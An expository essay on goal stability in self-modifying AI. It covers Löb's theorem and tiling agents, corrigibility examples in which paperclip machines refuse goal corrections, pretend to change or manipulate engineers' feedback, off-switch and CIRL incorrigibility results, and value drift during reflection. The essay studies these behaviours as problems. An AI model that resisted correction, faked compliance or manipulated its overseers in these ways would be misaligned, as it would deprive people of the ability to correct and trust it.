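Suppose an AI provides 100 units of help as it is. An upgrade would raise this to 120, but has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the AI's goal, leaving it providing none. The expected help after upgrading is 0.99 × 120 = 118.8 units, so the AI should accept. Now suppose the AI also places a terminal value of w on keeping its goal. Refusing the upgrade is then worth 100 + w, and accepting it is worth 118.8 + 0.99w. If w is more than 1,880, the AI will refuse, and its users will get 18.8 fewer units of expected help.

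This assumes that the AI has estimated the risk correctly. If the real chance of corruption is 30 per cent, the upgrade is worth only 0.7 × 120 = 84, and the AI would do better to refuse. With a w above 1,880, it refuses even though it believes the risk is 1 per cent. So valuing preservation for its own sake can help an agent that notices a danger but underestimates it.

Making goal preservation part of the top-level goal does much less for an agent that doesn't notice the danger. If the AI thinks the upgrade has no chance of corrupting its goal, refusing is worth 100 + w and accepting is worth 120 + w, so it accepts however large w is. The paperclip machine with the new vision software is in this position, and Goertzel was worried about this kind of unnoticed change. A large w would give the agent more reason to look for hidden dangers, but an agent that cares a great deal about A already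 has a strong reason to do so.

The reader's exception therefore seems to cover agents that can see a risk to their goals but don't give it enough weight. These include agents that are overconfident, discount the future more steeply than their designers would like, or choose carelessly, like the ones Tětek et al. studied. A newly built AI could easily have one of these faults. Its designers could try explaining the risk to it first, but it might not understand yet.

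Such an AI may later overcome the fault, and then the extra goal has only drawbacks. An agent that wants only A can make goal preservation a terminal value when this would help, but an agent that already has this value will be reluctant to remove it, because that would change its goals. Designers who want temporary protection should therefore specify when it ends.

Goertzel's 2020 supergoal, however, includes improving the agent's goal as well as preserving A. An agent that wants only A has no reason to improve its goal, so the reader's objection doesn't apply to this part.

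### Weather or choice

Goertzel and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about goal stability on a mailing list in May 2002. Goertzel argued that it is very hard to predict from first principles whether a complex system will be stable. People used to offer plausible arguments about the stability of the weather, until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became widely known. Goertzel thought that arguments about goal systems were no better, and that real study would begin only when researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

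Yudkowsky replied that a mind improving itself makes choices, unlike the weather. In his view, anyone who sees the process as random drift will miss whatever makes it more than drift, and so won't be able to build an AI with good and lasting goals. He thought the designers of a self-improving AI would have failed completely if an outside observer saw it as a complicated dynamical system rather than a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve.

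A thermostat illustrates Yudkowsky's idea. Outdoor temperature is hard to predict a month ahead, but indoor temperature is easy to predict because the thermostat corrects it. An agent that checks its goals and reverses unwanted changes could likewise be stable in an unpredictable world. However, a self-modifying agent can also alter the mechanism that checks and corrects its goals.

Suppose each of 100 rewrites shifts the agent's goal by 1 unit in a random direction. Without checks, the goal will typically end up about 10 units from where it began. If the agent catches and reverses 90 of the shifts, the distance falls to about 3. But the ten it misses may be alike, for example because its checks have a blind spot, and could all push the same way. The goal would then end up 10 units away despite the checks.

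Yudkowsky was right that choosing makes a difference, but how much depends on how good the checks are. Goertzel had reason to doubt that anyone could work this out without experiments. He no longer thinks researchers need to wait for an artificial chimpanzee, and in his 2024 paper he proposes testing metagoals on systems below human-level intelligence.

### Why an agent might want proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents whose checks are as strict as possible. An AI may improve itself thousands of times, so even a small risk each time adds up. If each change has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the goal, the goal has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 changes. Ordinary testing tends to leave small risks like this, which a mathematical proof rules out if its axioms are true. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that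 something like proof may suit certain changes, at least early on, when the AI is editing code that runs on a predictable computer chip.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what an agent that relies on proof can establish. A theory is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The theorem shows that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. A stronger theory may be able to prove that the first is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency either.

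In ordinary logic, an inconsistent theory can prove anything, including its own consistency. In 2004 Goertzel suggested that an inconsistent AI might escape the limits of systems based on proof, since chance or contact with the world could lead it to ideas that its axioms would never produce. Yudkowsky answered that proving more things helps only if the extra things tend to be true or useful. He favoured paraconsistent reasoning, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, but he thought an AI that believed both a statement and its negation must have made a mistake.

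### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved a more general result that makes the difficulty for self-modifying agents clearer. Suppose an agent reasons using a theory T. It would be natural for the agent to trust T, in the sense of accepting "if T proves P, then P" for any statement P. Löb showed that T can prove this only when it can also prove P itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Using Gödel's methods, one can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".
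2. If T proves L, then T can check the proof and so also prove that it proves L. From these two results, T can prove P. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 2, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can check this proof too, so T proves "T proves L".
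6. From steps 3 and 5, T proves P.

So if T could prove that it is trustworthy about every statement, it could prove every statement, including false ones. Gödel's theorem is a special case. Let P be "0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. If T could prove that, it could prove 0 = 1.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem outside arithmetic, in the standard logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. In these logics, an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it holds those beliefs, and believes whatever the logic proves. If the agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to it. Adding the usual assumption that whatever an agent knows is true then produces a contradiction.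 The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory, so being finite doesn't help an agent avoid the problem.

### Approving a successor

Suppose the paperclip machine takes an action only if T proves that the action is good, meaning it serves the machine's goal of making paperclips. The machine designs a faster successor with the same goal and the same rule, and tries to prove that everything the successor does will be good.

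The machine can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action is good. It still has to infer "this action is good" from "T proves this action is good", but by Löb's theorem it can do so only for actions it can already prove are good. It would therefore have to work out in advance everything the successor might do, and there would be little point in building a successor that thinks faster.

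Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve successors much like itself, so that the same pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A useful tiling agent must be able to trust a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do, a requirement they call the Vingean principle.

The obstacle arises even if the successor is no smarter than the original. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent considering a change to itself can't confirm that its present reasoning is sound. Refusing to build successors doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent still has to rely on what it will conclude tomorrow. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is just another part of its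 surroundings.

None of this implies that an agent's goals will change, because the consistency of a proof system is separate from the constancy of a goal. An agent could keep the same goal forever while reasoning in an inconsistent theory, or change its goal every week while reasoning in a consistent one. The two are connected only when an agent demands proof that a change to itself will preserve its goal. It then has to know both that its successor will have the right goal and that its successor's conclusions will be true.

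For this reason, writing preservation into the supergoal doesn't remove the obstacle. A machine with Goertzel's supergoal G would also have to prove that its successor's actions will serve A. It might put more weight on finding a trustworthy successor than the paperclip machine would, but it would be no better at recognising one. If it refused every change it couldn't prove safe, it might never change.

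One way around the obstacle is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the claim that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on up to T₅. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The fifth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another agent that uses T₀. Each generation also reasons less powerfully than the last, which is the opposite of self-improvement.

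Yudkowsky and Herreshoff improve on this with two constructions of an endless series of agents. In both, each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's reasoning power falls below a level fixed at the start. They say this only partly solves the underlying problem, and they found no satisfactory extension to agents that reason with probabilities.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's announcement doubted that the paper was worth the effort. One argued that there are so many possible models of advanced AI that work on any one of them is very unlikely to be relevant, and that one could just as well treat the Chinese economy as a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky agreed that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. But he thought someone who couldn't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a real chess program,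 and that goal stability might be similar. The comparison is a reasonable case for starting with simple models, but it doesn't show that real AIs will want proofs. People change how they think throughout their lives without proving that it is safe.

### Trust without proof

An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need proof that a change is safe, because it can accept a small chance of error if the expected benefit is large enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but that he didn't show that agents who reason this way would approve of their successors. The paper sketches theorems that begin to show this. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

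Many agents fail this test because of how they make decisions, even if their goals never change. In one example, Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100, but only to someone who would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After seeing heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that decides then will refuse. If it could modify itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

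An agent that follows updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. It hands over the $10 without having to modify itself first.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a single plan covering every situation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the results depend only on what it does and not on whether it modified itself to do it. It can achieve as much by planning to act differently as by rewriting itself to act that way. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

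Another version chooses each action separately, which is closer to how a real agent would work, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and doesn't remember its first choice when making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it pressed red the first time, the expected value of pressing red again is $4, and that of pressing green is $2. It may therefore press red both times, though it would have done better to modify itself into an agent that always presses green.

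Demski and colleagues rule out cases like this by assumption, and then prove that this agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either. The agent needs to know how it will decide later, but not exactly what it will do. But the proof requires each self-modification to change the agent's response to just one situation. It also requires that the agent, before it knows what its later choice will be, not underestimate how good that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

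A more realistic theorem would have to cover agents that are unsure of the results of calculations they haven't finished. Demski and colleagues suggest building on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, but so far they offer only conjectures about how.

Their results also seem to apply differently to the two ways of writing preservation into the supergoal. An agent that terminally values keeping its goals exactly as they are has, if anything, one more reason not to modify itself. But Goertzel's supergoal G requires the agent to create a new goal, so acting as if it had done so isn't enough. The outcome then depends on whether the agent modified itself as well as on what it did, which breaks the assumption behind the theorems. Such an agent may well prefer to rewrite itself.

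## When goals may be mistaken

An agent that keeps its goal through every rewrite also keeps any mistake in that goal. The paperclip machine's engineers might notice a mistake within a day. They told the machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it has filled a bin with clips so flimsy that they bend around a single sheet of paper. The engineers now want to change its goal to count only clips that can hold paper, but the machine might not let them.

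### Three machines and a correction

Suppose the machine can turn a coil of wire into either 100 flimsy clips or 40 sturdy ones. Imagine three versions of it:

- **Keeper** wants paperclips of any kind. It also wants to keep its present goal for its own sake, and values this as much as 30 paperclips.
- **Maker** wants only paperclips of any kind, and protects its goal because doing so leads to more of them.
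- **Learner** treats its instructions as evidence about what its goal should be. It began 90 per cent sure that flimsy clips count. Now that the engineers have told it otherwise, it is only 0.1 per cent sure.

| Machine | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | 100 + 30 = 130 | 40 | Refuses |
| Maker | 100 | 40 | Refuses |
| Learner | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | 40 | Accepts |

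Keeper and Maker judge the correction by the goal it would replace, and by that standard they would lose 60 paperclips. Yudkowsky gives a general version of the problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. An AI has three supergoals, and its programmers want to remove one. Its future self will pursue all three if it stops them, but only two if it doesn't. The AI prefers that all three be pursued, so it stops them.

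Wanting to keep a goal only as a means therefore doesn't make an agent correctable, though it does make the agent easier to bargain with. If the engineers offered to make 80 flimsy clips on another machine, accepting would be worth 120 to Maker, so it would agree. Keeper would still refuse. But the engineers would have to offer something for every correction, and Maker would do even better to accept the offer and only pretend to change. Yudkowsky makes the same point about pretending for an AI whose programmers threaten to destroy it unless it changes its goals.

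Treating consistency as a requirement of rationality doesn't help the engineers either. The goal of making any kind of paperclip and the goal of making sturdy ones are each consistent, so the requirement permits both.

It would be hard to tell Keeper from Maker by watching them refuse, and experiments on language models face the same difficulty. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on statements identifying them with one particular thing, such as their weights or their goal. Models trained to identify with their goal rejected changes that would end it 8 percentage points more often than the original models did. The training didn't make models more resistant to change overall, since they became less protective of other things. But a model could protect its goal more often because it values the goal's survival or because it wants the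 outcome the goal aims for.

### Goals as hypotheses

Keeper and Maker would both accept corrections to their subgoals. They could even agree in advance to drop any subgoal if they found evidence against it, because such evidence tends to appear only when the subgoal isn't working.

Learner treats its supergoals in the same way. Yudkowsky calls this external reference semantics. The agent's supergoals are hypotheses about something outside the agent, and like any hypotheses they may be wrong or incomplete. He calls that outside thing "Friendliness" in the case of an AI that its programmers want to be benevolent. Such an AI could understand its task in three ways:

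- It could pursue whatever its concept of Friendliness contains. It could then succeed by replacing the contents with something easy.
- It could pursue the particular description that the concept contains now. It would have no reason to replace the description, but would also resist programmers who tried to improve it.
- It could pursue the real thing that the description approximates. It would then welcome a better description, and would gain nothing by swapping in an easier one, just as changing "blue" to "green" in its concept of the sky wouldn't alter the sky.

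An AI that understands its task in the last way treats what its programmers say as data. Yudkowsky imagines one that is 90 per cent sure some action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmers mistakenly call it unFriendly in only 9 of those. It is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and the programmers say so in 9,000. If the AI hears them call the action unFriendly, the probability that it is Friendly falls to

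9 / (9 + 9,000) ≈ 0.001

This is where Learner's figure of 0.1 per cent comes from. Silence from the programmers is also evidence, because in this example they are more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one. If they say nothing, the AI becomes about 95 per cent sure that the action is Friendly.

Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep consulting its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that both are true is 81 per cent. Doubt about the description usually doesn't affect the AI's choice, because the same doubt applies to every plan, but it matters if one plan would stop the AI from learning more. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks its programmers and a 50 per cent chance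 if it doesn't. Asking raises its chance of success by 40 percentage points, which is easily worth a short delay.

Yudkowsky warns against giving an AI the goal of satisfying its programmers, though this might seem simpler. In his story, a programmer tells his AI to love its parents, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. The programmer tries to fix this with a higher goal, but the AI interprets that goal as maximizing his satisfaction with its goals, and decides to rewire his brain so that anything will satisfy him.

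Attaching probabilities to the supergoals isn't enough either. If a "probability" is just a number that rises when someone presses a key, the AI may come to care about the key. The AI needs to treat the key press as a sign of something else, and so as worthless if the AI pressed the key itself.

Learner still has one goal that it doesn't treat as a hypothesis. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to realize the values that someone has described in an envelope. As Bostrom points out, learning can change the AI's beliefs about what those values are, but not its goal of realizing them. The AI would have the same reason to refuse a different envelope as Maker has to refuse the engineers. So Learner, too, protects its deepest goal as a means to achieving it. The engineers can correct Learner because that goal is about something they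 know more about than it does.

### How far a learner will listen

Learner trusted the engineers a great deal, assuming that they wrongly condemned only one good product in ten thousand. If it had thought they wrongly condemned one in ten, it would still be 50 per cent sure that flimsy clips count after hearing that they don't. A batch of flimsy clips would then be worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to it, which is more than 40, so it would go on making them.

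*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that an agent is likely to let people switch it off if it is unsure of its utility function and believes that they know it. How far it defers to them depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in theirs.

Programmers can't fix this by assuring the AI that they are reliable. If the AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they are unreliable, the assurance won't change its estimate, because it would expect unreliable programmers to say the same thing. A new AI may have little other evidence, since even its belief that programmers know what they are talking about probably came from the programmers. Yudkowsky accepts that this is circular, but he thinks the circularity is harmless if the programmers really are reliable.

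The agent's model of what people want may also leave something out. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a system designed to learn people's values may ignore a command to shut down if its model of those values is wrong. To avoid this, it would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation. Learner, for example, is unsure whether flimsy clips count, but if its designers never included the possibility that factory noise matters, complaints about noise won't teach it that noise matters.

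*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) identifies a different risk. An agent that accepts feedback has an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that makes a high score easier to get. Learner could score 100 instead of 40 by talking the engineers into saying that flimsy clips count. It would have reason to do this if its goal were whatever the engineers end up saying. If it treated their words as evidence instead, it should recognize that statements it manipulated them into making are not evidence, but designers would have to make sure that it reasons this way.

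Some researchers would rather not rely on the agent's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method for modifying any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates to it. The standard result about switching an agent off, by contrast, assumes that the agent is already trying to serve a person's goals. If the method works in practice, engineers could apply it even to a machine like Maker.

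### Reasoning towards a goal

Learner depends on someone else knowing the right goal, but the engineers may not fully know their own goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples, C-clamps, a clip 20 nanometres long or a clip in a computer simulation would count as paperclips. Nobody could answer every question like this in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity would have to work out some of the answers itself.

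An old argument holds that a machine can't learn a new final goal. If it changes its final goal for a reason, then the standard behind that reason was its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't change what someone ultimately wants.

Petersen's answer comes from specificationism, the view that practical reasoning partly consists of making vague ends more specific. For example, Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money. This could be described as finding a better means to the happiness he always wanted, though "happiness" is so vague that finding a means to it is hard to separate from deciding what it is.

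On this account, the machine tests each way of specifying its goal by how well it fits with the others and with what the machine believes. It would reject a goal that both required and prohibited clips under 20 nanometres, and a goal of making clips from a material it believes doesn't exist. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. If so, the machine doesn't need to value coherence to use it.

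Coherence alone won't make the machine good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard points out that a Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering could be thoroughly coherent. Petersen therefore adds an argument about time, using an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen suggests that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves instead of plotting against them.

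Software can copy itself, so an artificial agent will find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goals. Petersen argues that it will also find no sharp line between itself and its predecessors, including its designers. It will therefore look for a goal that its designers would recognize, in this case making useful paperclips. The designers' own goals came partly from other people, so the machine will end up seeking coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning.

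The argument seems weakest where it moves from successors to predecessors. Maker has a reason to build successors that share its goal, because they will make more paperclips, but it has no such reason to adopt its engineers' goal, which would lead to fewer. Similarly, a woman can know that her parents raised her to take over the family bakery without concluding that she wants to.

Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to program exactly, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and size.

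Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, questions the hope that an intelligent machine would reconsider a bad goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might be able to reconsider it, and might even write excellent papers on ethics, but it would have no motive to change the goal if that meant fewer paperclips. People do sometimes revise their final goals, but Dung replies that a machine's goal may be more like their most basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. He adds that engineers can already train capable systems to pursue almost any reward, and that some game-playing programs go round in circles because this earns points.

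Petersen could answer that Dung's machine already has a definite goal, whereas his own is still working out its goal. The distinction is fair, but in practice a half-specified goal may already favour some ways of completing it over others. For example, a machine whose goal is "as many paperclips as possible" has a reason to choose the definition of "paperclip" that is easiest to satisfy.

Seeking coherence also works better if the right answers fit together. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that true things connect in a "web of truth" while lies don't. Queloz (2025) quotes this and asks whether truths about what is right or valuable also form a single system. If they do, an agent whose values are mostly right could use them to find its mistakes. But if some genuine values conflict, an agent seeking coherence might treat one of them as a mistake and remove it.

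### Processes that stop when they approve of themselves

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), Stuart Armstrong observes that an agent revising its values until they cohere normally stops when it no longer feels any urge to change them. By then it is judging its values by those same values, and the ones it started with no longer count. So all we know about the final values is that they are consistent under reflection, meaning that the agent approves of them, and this can be true of terrible values.

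Mistakes made while reconciling conflicting values tend to end the process too early. Armstrong gives the example of someone trying to reconcile a belief in preserving cultures with a belief in individual freedom, which is difficult. If they drop one of the two at any point, the task becomes much easier, and the dropped value is unlikely to return.

Suppose each round of revision has a 2 per cent chance of dropping freedom from an agent's goals by mistake, and no later round restores it. The chance that freedom is gone is about 33 per cent after 20 rounds and 87 per cent after 100. If each later round also had a 2 per cent chance of restoring it, the chance that it was missing would never rise above 50 per cent.

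*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments in which language models revised themselves. Across the six models tested, where a model settled depended more on which model it was than on what it was trying to optimize. None developed values that favoured deception or harm, and honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in most runs for every model.

This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it gives little evidence about a model that starts with bad values, because the three shared values were there from the first version. The study also measured the models' stated values, not their behavior. One model, GPT-4o, kept the same vocabulary through more than 100 revisions that a blind judge couldn't tell apart from the versions before them.

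Armstrong lists several remedies that designers could try, including reducing errors in the process, specifying the right values at the start, keeping the agent close to its starting point, and learning to recognize and avoid bad outcomes. One reader suggested that an agent should never resolve an inconsistency in a way that makes its morality simpler. Armstrong had proposed something similar, that the result should be about as complex as human values.

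This would stop an agent from throwing away freedom to make things easier, but it would also block some improvements. Another reader gave the example of someone with one set of moral rules for people of one race and another for everyone else. Using the same rules for everyone would make this person's morality simpler and much better.

An agent could still lose some of its values after removing every contradiction among them. According to a further comment, people in the West care less than they once did about honouring their ancestors, though doing so fits reasonably well with their other values. Honouring ancestors takes effort, and they can't object if people stop. A self-improving agent could neglect a demanding value in the same way until it disappeared.

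### The case for tolerating inconsistency

If resolving a conflict can destroy something valuable, an agent might do better to live with the conflict. Stenseke and colleagues defend this view for language models under all six of their notions of moral consistency. They propose treating consistency as a defeasible norm, under which a model should be consistent unless it has a recognizable moral or contextual reason not to be, and should be open about any such reason.

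A model that normally keeps secrets might reveal one to prevent an attack. If it explains why, its users can judge whether the exception was right, and if they disagree, its designers learn something about its values. Suppose Maker had also had a faint preference for clips that hold paper, which conflicted with its desire to make as many clips as possible. It could have become consistent by deleting that preference, but the preference was the only part of its goals that matched what the engineers wanted.

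*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses formal logic to look for contradictions between language models' answers to different prompts. In one case, fair distribution is a strict obligation in one answer, but in another, favouring the busiest branches might be justified even if it makes access somewhat less equal. The models' answers changed when the prompts made different things seem useful.

Stenseke and his co-authors wouldn't have to excuse a model that is inconsistent when a question is reworded. Their norm permits an exception only for a reason that the model makes clear, and rewording is rarely a good reason. The harder problem is that a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has just said, so someone would have to check that the reason actually explains the exception.

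Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that developers should train models to be more consistent. They blame several faults, including confident wrong answers and excessive tailoring to individual users, on specifying and judging each output separately. They would also train models to behave as the models say they do. Pres is also one of Stenseke's co-authors, and the two positions are compatible because a model could describe its own behaviour accurately and still make exceptions to its moral rules. Its reasons would be worth hearing only if it described itself accurately.

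### Values that depend on context

Everything so far assumes that an agent has goals it could state and correct. The pseudonymous writer DragonGod rejects this picture in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023). The essay defines strong coherence as having terminal goals that never change, or acting to maximize a single fixed utility function. DragonGod thinks that people and other animals don't work like this, and that powerful AI systems probably won't either. In DragonGod's view, their values influence decisions more or less strongly depending on the context.

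The essay's main evidence comes from evolution. Play, friendship and love helped animals survive and reproduce, but animals seem to value them for their own sake, not as a means of spreading their genes. This suggests that selecting for one result can produce a creature with many separate values, none of which is that result. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation.

An agent like this has no single goal that would make it refuse a correction. It may still refuse one, because the values most active at the time may be the ones the correction threatens. But the engineers might be able to wait, or raise the matter in a different setting, which wouldn't work on Maker.

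Several readers replied that such an agent would change. One expected it to examine its mix of influences and reorganize them into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wants. DragonGod objected that this assumes what it needs to prove, and said they would refuse a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximizer. Another reader, taking a middle position, said that agents will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about, but won't want to become maximizers in every respect because that would go against preferences they already have.

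Another reply was that an agent could keep its own values and still build a separate machine that maximizes a fixed goal, as people may be about to do. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design such machines, and that the search-like methods people use don't produce them. The reader thought that with enough determination, someone could always get a mind to check each of its plans against a fixed goal, however inefficient and unwise that might be.

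One commenter considered a case where the system closest to what designers want, among those they can build, is incoherent. They could build it and hope that its values survive if it later makes itself more coherent. Or they could build a system that is coherent from the start but whose values are further from what they want. The commenter thought the incoherent system was risky, but that the coherent one seemed worse.
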